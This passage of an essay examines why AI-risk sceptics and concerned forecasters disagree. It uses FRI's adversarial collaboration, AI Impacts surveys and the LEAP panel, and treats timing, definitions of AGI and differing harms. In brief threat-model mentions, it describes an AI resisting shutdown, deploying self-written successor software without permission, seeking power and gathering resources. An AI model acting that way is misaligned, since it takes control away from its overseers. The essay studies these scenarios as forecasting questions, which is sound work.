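Rosenberg and colleagues needed one probability for the crux to calculate the value of discrimination, so they combined Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% into 22% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The average gap would then be 21.7 points, about one point less than now, given a 22% chance of a 30.3-point gap and a 78% chance of a 19.2-point gap. They report 21.48 points, or 5.35% less than now, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and convert the percentage back into points.

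### Why the best shared crux closes so little

Bad news would push Blake and Yael further apart, because she would react strongly and he would barely react. All of the expected convergence comes from the case where METR finds nothing and Yael becomes slightly less worried. Even then, her estimate would be 19.4%, because seven decades would remain before the deadline.

The rules of probability also limit how much anyone can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. If they did, their current estimate should already be higher. Likewise, Yael's 22.9% already accounts for a 31.5% chance of bad news from METR.

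The groups were also uncertain about different things. Among questions that resolve by 2030, each would learn most from whether its own kind of expert changed their minds. That meant whether superforecasters would become more worried for the median sceptic, and whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates for the median concerned participant. The median sceptic would not update if those researchers did halve their estimates. For the median pair, learning the answer to the question about the researchers should be expected to widen the disagreement by about 10%.

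The 5% refers to a single question, and FRI didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, so it doesn't follow that 95% of the disagreement will still be there in 2030. The answers were also unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected two escalating AI disasters to raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour with a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants also said that most policy changes would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because of policy.

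These results are weaker evidence against the timing view than they seem. They do suggest that the two groups did not disagree much about the pace of AI this decade. The sceptics gave slightly higher odds than the concerned group on a question about AI coding (70% against 65%), and higher odds that AI would solve novel mathematical problems (20% against 10%). But someone who expects the danger to come in the 2400s would learn little about it from what happens by 2030, so we would expect weak short-term cruxes if the two sides disagree about the coming centuries.

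### Disagreements that go beyond AI

Rosenberg and colleagues came to think that part of the dispute had little to do with AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them.

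A concerned participant, Teshi, described two ways of reasoning that lead to opposite answers. The sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. Teshi and others listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With five steps at 50% each, the sceptical method gives about a 3% chance of extinction, and the concerned method gives about a 3% chance of survival. Three sceptics named the long chain of necessary steps as their main disagreement with the other side.

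They also differed over evidence. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, for example that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. The sceptics tended to think such arguments show only that something is possible, and wanted to see it happen. This explains why a finding by METR would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, while a theoretical solution to the alignment problem would leave it unchanged. (The same solution would cut the concerned group's median from 25% to 2%.)

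*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on a popular podcast, reaches a compatible conclusion, that the two sides differ mainly in their causal models and forecasts rather than their morals. These findings don't rule out a disagreement about timing, which can result from different views of how the world works. For example, someone who believes that new technology always takes longer to spread than its inventors expect will predict a late arrival date and also a low risk by 2100.

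### The evidence for timing

One participant suggested that FRI ask about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period, and the answers are the best evidence that timing matters. The outcomes included extinction through human misuse of AI, extinction that an AI causes deliberately or by accident, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table gives each group's median probability that AI causes at least one of these.

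| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40% because medians don't have to add up.)

Over the whole millennium the two groups give similar probabilities, but after 2100 the sceptics are more pessimistic. Their probability is four times the concerned group's for the 22nd century and twenty times for the eight centuries after that. People who thought AI was basically safe would not answer like this. The timing view predicts this pattern, because it holds that the concerned group expects humanity to have either survived the danger or succumbed to it by 2100, while the sceptics expect the danger to come later.

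FRI also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. At the end of the study, the sceptics listed the best arguments for their side. One theme was that 2100 is too soon for AI that could cause extinction, even if such AI will come eventually. Rosenberg and colleagues did not find that theme in the concerned group's summaries of the sceptical case, so the concerned group may have underrated how much timing mattered to the sceptics.

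The thousand-year figures have another possible reading, because even very different yearly risks add up to similar overall risks over a long enough period. The sceptics' 7.6% before 2100 works out at about 0.1% a year, and their 12% for the following century at only slightly more. A forecaster could reach those numbers by assuming a low, steady risk, without assuming that dangerous AI will arrive late. The survey can't distinguish such a forecaster from one like James.

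### Separating the deadline from the list of harms

When FRI extended the deadline by more than nine centuries and also added harms much milder than an existential catastrophe, the concerned group's estimate rose from 20% to 40% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 30%. Because both the deadline and the harms changed, these numbers don't show that the disagreement vanishes when people are given more time. 80,000 Hours came close to saying that it does when it announced that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years.

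The survey asked about the wider list for 2100 as well, which makes it possible to change one thing at a time.

| Harm | Deadline | Concerned | Sceptical | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points | 167 |
| Wider list | 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 points | 4.6 |
| Wider list | 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 |

When the disagreement is measured as a ratio, most of the convergence comes from widening the list of harms. Adding milder outcomes reduces the ratio from 167 to 4.6 with the deadline unchanged, about three-quarters of the total change on a logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the wider list increases the disagreement, and only the later deadline reduces it. By either measure, the later deadline brings the groups closer together on the wider list, so that part of the evidence for timing holds up.

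This view may not hold for extinction, however. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. The medians were 3% and 0.01% for accidental extinction, and 0.5% and 0.03% for extinction through human misuse. But the sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being. So at least some of what the sceptics fear is people using AI in ways that make life much worse, while the concerned group mostly fears AI killing everyone. Because the main results give these separate outcomes only for 2100, they don't show whether the sceptics' estimate for extinction later rises to match the concerned group's, or whether the sceptics' 30% by 3023 consists largely of milder disasters.

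FRI also tested whether the groups disagreed only about whether a few people would survive. Many sceptics had stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, so FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1%, and the other group's was 32%. The sceptics thought this more likely than an existential catastrophe, but their estimate was still low for a disaster that could leave billions alive, and the gap between the groups in percentage points was wider than before.

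### What happens when the groups assume the same events

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100. The term meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. The sceptics therefore expected AI to outperform people at most mental work, but they denied that this would lead to a catastrophe by 2100.

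Rosenberg and colleagues described in advance what a disagreement about dates would look like. If two groups differ over how soon AI will be able to improve itself but agree that this would be dangerous, they should give similar estimates of the risk when told to assume that it has happened. Several of the cruxes test this, and the table shows each group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event in the crux occurs.

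| Assumed event | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, an AI writes better AI-writing software unasked and deploys it without permission | 30% | 0.21% |
| By 2030, the computing needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 32% | 0.30% |
| By 2070, the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year | 26% | 0.5% |

The sceptics' estimates rise two to five times above their usual 0.1%, so timing matters to them somewhat, but their estimates remain more than 50 times lower than the concerned group's. This remaining gap is the strongest evidence in the study against the timing view, because it comes from asking people directly and doesn't depend on any model of how timing and risk combine.

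This evidence isn't conclusive, because participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 2030 questions and may have imagined different versions of the same event. A sceptic might picture a harmless program that technically meets the description, while a worried researcher pictures one that is out of control. Participants interpreted explosive growth in very different ways. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four thought it would make no difference, with disagreement within both sides. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously capable AI, others as a sign that people had managed to control it.

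Dates matter more to the concerned group. If corporate investment in AI fell by 2030 to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 10% instead of about 25%. The sceptics' estimate would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, which is too small a change to affect the gap.

### The timing share depends on the milestone

Applying the previous section's formula (probability of arrival multiplied by conditional risk) to these medians gives a timing share. The results are rough because these are group medians.

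With powerful AI as the milestone, the concerned group's 20% risk and 88% chance of arrival imply a risk of about 23% if powerful AI arrives. The sceptics' 0.12% and 90% imply about 0.13%. Swapping the arrival probabilities barely changes the groups' overall risk estimates. The concerned group's would rise slightly, because the sceptics were marginally more confident that powerful AI would arrive. By this calculation, timing explains none of the gap, and the groups' estimates of how dangerous powerful AI will be differ by a factor of about 170.

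That calculation could miss a disagreement about dates within the century, because FRI asked whether powerful AI would exist by 2100, not when it would arrive. Suppose the concerned group expects it in 2035 and the sceptics in 2085, and both think the annual risk is constant once it arrives. The concerned group's estimate would then cover 65 years of danger and the sceptics' 15. Adopting the later date would cut the concerned group's estimate from 20% to about 5%, and adopting the earlier one would raise the sceptics' from 0.12% to about 0.5%. Timing would matter much more than the calculation suggests, but in either case the two groups' estimates would still differ by a factor of about 40.

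The result is very different if the milestone is AI displacing humans as the main force in the world. Nobody gave a probability that this would happen by 2100, so it has to be guessed from the median years, which are 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. If the yearly chance is constant from 2023 and the total reaches 50% by each group's median year, the chance of displacement by 2100 is 91% for the concerned group and 12% for the sceptics. But the sceptics may think displacement in the first few decades is much less likely than a constant yearly chance implies, so the last row of the table assumes 1%.

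| Milestone | Arrival by 2100 (concerned, sceptical) | Conditional risk (concerned, sceptical) | Gap closed if the concerned adopt the sceptics' dates | Gap closed if the sceptics adopt the concerned group's dates | Logarithmic timing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | 88%, 90% | 23%, 0.13% | −2% | 0% | 0% |
| Displacement, constant yearly chance | 91%, 12% | 22%, 1% | 88% | 4% | 40% |
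| Displacement, sceptics at 1% by 2100 | 91%, 1% | 22%, 12% | Over 99% | 54% | 88% |

The timing view is nearly right in the last row, because the groups would differ less than twofold about what happens once AI has displaced humans. An advocate of the view could fairly argue that displacement is the relevant milestone, since an AI with as much power over people as people have over other animals is more clearly a potential threat to the species than software that outperforms an accountant.

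But the year in which AI displaces humans depends on what people allow AI to do as well as on what it can do. FRI asked sceptics why they expected some 350 years between powerful AI and displacement. They said that a long tail of important tasks would still need humans, that machines would be slow to match human physical abilities, and that people might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave that last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Sceptics also thought that AI might remain a tool, or that human institutions and other AIs might keep it under control. Three of the eleven sceptics said that displacement would never happen.

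Some of those are reasons to expect slow progress, and others are reasons to expect people to stay in charge however fast progress is. A sceptic who answers 2450 because they think AI will remain a tool for centuries disagrees about control, but anyone who puts that year into the formula will treat it as a disagreement about time.

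## The view that they mean different things by advanced AI

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, disagreement about timing explained none of the gap in risk estimates when the milestone was powerful AI, but most of it when the milestone was AI displacing humans as the main force in the world. People who argue about AGI rarely specify a milestone, so they may be giving dates for different events. For example, one person might mean software that could do any office job and expect it in 2032, while another means machines that could also wire houses and nurse patients for less than human workers cost, and expects them in 2070. These two people might agree on when each event will happen.

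Confusion over what "advanced AI" means could also affect estimates of conditional risk. If it explains most of the dispute, people should give similar dates when they answer the same precisely worded question, and similar risk estimates when they have the same AI in mind.

### The definitions in use

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed researchers about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when people could build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers do. For both, the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is part of the job. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, used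 a lower bar that AI could clear while remaining worse than people at nearly a tenth of economically relevant tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition of AGI, written for the institute's panel of experts, that excludes physical work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how AI will automate AI research, sets out five milestones on the path to superintelligence.

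| Milestone | Mental work | Physical work | Cost | Release or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, better than human workers | Every task | Cheaper than human workers | Not required |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better than human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than human workers | Not required |
| Human-level machine intelligence (2019 survey) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | Counts towards the 90% | No limit stated | Not required |
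| The panel's AGI | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | Not required | At most five times the cost of human labour | Must be on sale |
| Automated coder | All the coding at a company building AGI | Not required | No limit stated | Not required |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research and development, with judgement as good as the top human researcher's | Not required | No limit stated | Not required |
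| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, with twice the lead over the top researcher that the top researcher has over the median one | Not required | No limit stated | Not required |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top experts | Not required | No limit stated | Not required |
| Artificial superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, with twice the lead over the best humans that they have over the median professional | Not required | No limit stated | Not required |

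Definitions that set different conditions on cost, robots and release can give dates decades apart. Suppose that in 2030 an AI company has a system that beats top experts at all mental work, but keeps it for internal research. The company starts selling the system in 2032 at ten times the cost of human labour, and by 2034 the price is less than five times that cost. Robots that can do every physical job cheaply follow in 2050. Someone who foresaw all this perfectly would date top-human-expert-dominating AI to 2030, the panel's AGI to 2034 and HLMI to 2050. A person worried about losing control of AI would date the start of the risk to 2030, because a system doesn't need customers or robots to design its successors. An economist studying unemployment would find the later dates more useful.

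The faster a person expects AI to improve, the less the choice of milestone matters. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would within three. If he is right, two people who date "advanced AI" by those two milestones will probably differ by only a few years. But the project's simulations also include futures in which progress stalls until someone builds more computing hardware, and in those futures the same two people could be decades apart.

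### When a survey changes the wording

AI Impacts has asked about both HLMI and full automation of labour since its first survey in 2016. The table gives the year by which each has a 50% chance of happening, according to researchers' combined forecasts.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
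| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecasts put full automation after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but it should arrive no later than HLMI. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation too. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first round of the survey, 352 researchers gave full automation a 10% chance within 20 years but a 50% chance only after about 122.

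AI Impacts assigns versions of its questions at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from one group being more sceptical. Grace and her colleagues don't know what causes it, but they suggest several possibilities in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents also estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last. Thinking about a hard case may have led them to give later dates.

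The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* adds that respondents may have included physical work only when they thought about occupations, or may have counted adoption despite the instructions. The first possibility doesn't fit well with their answers about which occupations would be automated last, where the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences, with 77.

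The format of the question can also change the forecast date, even when the definition stays the same. Half of the researchers gave the probability of HLMI by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the years by which they thought HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

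The headline dates also depend on the analysis. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts first fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. A date such as 2116 is especially sensitive to these choices because it lies far beyond the latest year that half of the respondents were usually asked about.

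The AI Futures Project describes the 2023 survey as giving an AGI date of 2047 or 2116, "depending on the definition". That is true, but the two definitions are nearly identical, so the 69-year gap is poor evidence that researchers had two different machines in mind. It suggests that many of them had no settled date for either definition.

The three versions of the survey's extinction question had similar problems.

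| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

By a rough calculation, the difference in means between the first two versions could be due to chance, but the fall from 47% to 41% in the last column probably isn't, so at least some researchers noticed the deadline.

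Asking specifically about loss of control raised the estimates, though it should have lowered them, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. A more specific description may bring a vivid story to mind or remind people of a danger they had left out. In either case, two researchers with the same beliefs could give 5% and 10% because they had read different versions of the question.

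Other changes to a question's format can affect answers far more. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and their answers may vary less, but nobody has shown that the way a question is asked doesn't affect them.

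AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a later round of the survey, from 2024, and sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### The expert panel's date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the tournament and the adversarial collaboration, started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, and the panel is due to run until 2028. It has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. They answer a new set of questions each month and explain their reasoning. Many of the questions resolve within a few years, so FRI will be able to check who was right.

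Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, FRI asked about AGI using the unusually careful definition in the table above. It measures AI against how well professionals performed in 2025, so people who get better at their jobs by using AI don't raise the standard. It also requires AI to succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation, so failure in just one could delay the date of AGI.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with an expected date of 2047.

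The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the 50% chance by 2050 is conditional on that. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does arrive this century gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in roughly the late 2050s.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, and for the year in which that would happen, rather than when AGI would exist. Panellists might take years to agree, since someone first has to test the system in a great many professions. An expert who thinks a qualifying system will go on sale in 2040 could therefore consistently answer 2045. Panellists could also declare AGI too early. The panel is due to end in 2028, so for most of the dates in question the vote is hypothetical.

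Even FRI's announcement contains two definitions of AGI. The main text compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote sets a higher standard and doesn't mention cost. People arguing about AGI on podcasts are probably at least as inconsistent in how they define it.

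### The three-scenario question

In the first LEAP survey, FRI described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, but rarely solves hard scientific problems. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any software engineer and compresses years of research into days. FRI then asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. FRI's report originally described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked how panellists would choose, not how likely each scenario was.

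A forecast of how many panellists will choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. Two forecasters might both answer 23% while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. One might be certain that progress won't be rapid, but expect 23% of the panel to misjudge it. The other might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panellist chooses the rapid scenario, and that otherwise none will.

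The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that even asking for the panel's most common choice would distort the result. Someone might think rapid progress is 23% likely, and expect the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. They should then give a 36% chance that the panel chooses "rapid", because the panel could choose it wrongly. The same problem applies to the AGI question, where the 80% is the chance of a majority verdict and could be higher or lower than the chance of AGI itself.

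Nobody knows which question the panellists had in mind when they answered. The scenarios took up more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. After the criticism, FRI corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Asking about votes made sense because FRI can count them in 2030, when people may still be arguing about whether progress was rapid. Karger added that the report's main findings rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepts that the error doesn't undermine them. But titotal would have asked for the probability directly and added a question about votes for scoring.

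Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario is demanding. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, so people who expected less had no lower option to choose. FRI also heard from people who thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, while others who had read the same detailed description thought it was far off. Even with a shared definition, people will give different dates if they disagree about whether today's AI meets it.

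### How far apart people are when they answer the same question

Experts and superforecasters give very similar answers to LEAP's precisely worded questions. Their median dates for AGI are three years apart. When FRI asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, experts gave a 35% chance that it would match electricity and a 24% chance that it would match agriculture. Superforecasters gave 34% and 23%. FRI also asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, while the public said 2037.

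These medians hide large disagreements between individual experts. One question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. Across the panel's questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Since the experts all read the same wording, most of their disagreement must have another source, unless they interpreted the wording very differently.

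The gap can be even larger between people with different experience of AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff may know more, or people who expect fast progress may be more likely to join an AI company. Respondents may also interpret "Nobel-level" differently, but probably not differently enough to explain a gap of 52 percentage points.

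People's dates also don't follow the difficulty of the milestone as closely as this view implies. HLMI is much harder to achieve than the panel's AGI, because it includes every physical task and has to cost less than human labour. Yet AI researchers in 2023 put HLMI at 2047, the same year that superforecasters in 2026 gave for the panel's AGI. If the dates depended mainly on definitions, we would expect a much earlier date for the panel's AGI. The comparison is loose, though, because the two groups and their questions differed in other ways.

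### Whether people who picture the same AI see the same risk

In the 2023 survey, 2,704 researchers had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. About 42% of researchers gave it less than 5%, 38% gave it 10% or more, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. They had all read the same definition of HLMI, and disagreement about when it would arrive shouldn't have mattered much, since the question assumed it would.

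The extinction questions, which didn't define the AI, also had medians of 5% or 10%. Defining it may have reduced the highest estimates, since the mean was 9% here and 16.2% for the general extinction question. But people who assume that HLMI exists should give a higher risk than people who also allow for the chance that nobody builds it. The lower mean may instead come from having to divide 100% among five outcomes, three of which were neutral or good.

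One comparison between surveys suggests that definitions affect risk estimates. The 2016, 2019 and 2022 surveys all recruited researchers who had published at the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016 and 2022, when HLMI meant beating people at every task. The median was 2% in 2019, when HLMI meant beating people at 90% of tasks. We would expect a lower estimate if people think a weaker AI is less dangerous. But the surveys also differed in other ways, and even if the definition caused the whole difference, a factor of 2.5 is small compared with the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups.

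People might disagree much less about unemployment, a more ordinary harm, if they agreed about what AI will be able to do. Sacher and colleagues found that American workers who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that the link is very similar among Anthropic staff. The staff expect AI to take over far more of their work, but the two groups seem to largely agree about how that would affect employment.

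In the adversarial collaboration, both groups read the same definition of powerful AI and were about equally confident that it would exist by 2100, but their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe were still far apart. Different definitions can't explain much of that gap, unless the participants interpreted the same definition very differently.

Someone who holds this view could reply that the definition was incomplete. The milestones in the table specify what AI can do, but not whether it has goals of its own or how much people let it do unsupervised. Two people could agree that AI will outperform humans at 95% of jobs while one pictures a tool and the other an agent with its own plans. The 2023 survey offers some support for this. Researchers estimated how likely various traits were in at least some leading AI systems in 2043, and they disagreed about all of them. Over 80% thought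 it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, but "take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median below an even chance.

A fuller definition could specify that the AI seeks power, and people's risk estimates might then move closer together. But the sceptics would have no reason to raise their overall estimate, because they could accept the definition and still doubt that anyone will build such a system.

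## The view that they worry about different harms

Suppose two people agree that AI already treats some job applicants unfairly, and that it has a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. One spends her career fighting bias in hiring software and calls talk of extinction a distraction. The other works to prevent extinction and thinks biased software is a side issue. They would sound like opponents in a public debate, although they agree on every forecast.

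On this view, much of the dispute about AI risk arises because the two sides worry about different harms. Their estimates should therefore come closer when someone asks both about the same harm.

### The case for present harms and the case for the largest one

Critics of extinction talk start with harms that have already happened. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists many of them, including discrimination by biased systems, mass surveillance, false content produced at scale and job losses from automation. Critics also object to how much wealth and power AI gives to a few companies. Researchers can measure these harms and identify the people affected, which they can't do for extinction. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there. His point is that people can't do useful work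 on such a problem now, which could be true even if the danger is real.

Many critics also think that talking about extinction is itself harmful. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) reports that the technology critic Paris Marx calls apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products look more powerful and ordinary harms look smaller. Events in September 2026 seem to weaken the argument about regulation. That month, fear of extinction accompanied a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence and calls from the heads of the largest AI companies for slower development, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans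 Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) relies on a rule from safety engineering: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. For a harm that could kill eight billion, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

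The sceptical group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. That is about 12,000 times Price's limit, so by his rule even the sceptics should take the danger seriously. But the comparison depends on how much time counts as one flight. On the sceptics' estimate, the risk per flight is still about 150 times the limit if each year until 2100 is a flight, but falls below the limit if each day is.

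One objection is that the rule would let anyone demand attention by describing a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities in the AI case are far from tiny and come from leading scientists in the field. He accepts that other leading scientists disagree, but he thinks the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss the risk, because wrongly dismissing it would do much more harm than wrongly taking it seriously.

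Price's rule is that people should not ignore the largest harm, but it doesn't set how much of their time or money that harm should get. He recommends working on both kinds of risk. A critic could accept everything he says and still want nine-tenths of the funding to go to present harms.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

People often describe this as a dispute between those who care about near-term risks and those who care about long-term ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels combine four separate questions:

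- when the harm occurs
- how capable the AI has to be to cause it
- how certain or well understood the harm is
- how severe it would be.

Some definitions use one criterion for near-term issues and another for long-term issues. The policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by when they occur, as those that society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly with much more advanced AI. Such definitions leave out some worries, such as that present-day software might change what people expect of privacy, with effects that last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected the lasting effects of current AI partly because those effects fit neither label.

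The table applies the four questions to some invented examples.

| Worry | When | AI required | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased software rejects job applicants | Now | Today's | Well documented | Serious for those affected |
| Constant data collection wears away privacy | Over decades | Today's | Uncertain | Affects whole societies |
| AI replaces most office workers by 2045 | Within 20 years | More advanced | Disputed | Affects whole societies |
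| Superintelligence kills everyone by 2030 | Within four years | Far more advanced | Disputed | Extreme |

In 2020, most people who discussed the last kind of harm probably thought it was decades away, so "long-term" seemed a natural name. The name now fits badly. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 put the chance at "maybe 20%" that misaligned AI would, within a year, leave people dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage.

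The labels can also make people misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was not an existential threat, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Etzioni was criticising, had never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed more about whether work on the problem was important and useful yet. Etzioni had treated this disagreement about planning horizons as one about arrival dates.

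Some people have different priorities because they have different values. They may think we owe more to people alive today than to future generations, or that we should help the worst-off first. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that someone who wants to help the worst-off first will probably choose to work on fairness, whatever they think about uncertain or extreme risks. But both reasons for putting present harms first become weaker if the catastrophe could come within a decade, since it would kill people who are alive now, including the worst-off. Someone who changes their mind about when advanced AI will arrive could therefore change their priorities without changing their values.

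### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that present harms and existential risk are less separate than both sides tend to assume. She distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

A *decisive* catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event. In the standard example, someone tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. It gathers computing power, which makes it better at gathering more, and nothing else in the world is strong enough to stop it.

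An *accumulative* catastrophe starts with many smaller disruptions, none of which could end civilisation on its own. Together they weaken society's ability to recover, until society collapses after a shock that it would once have survived.

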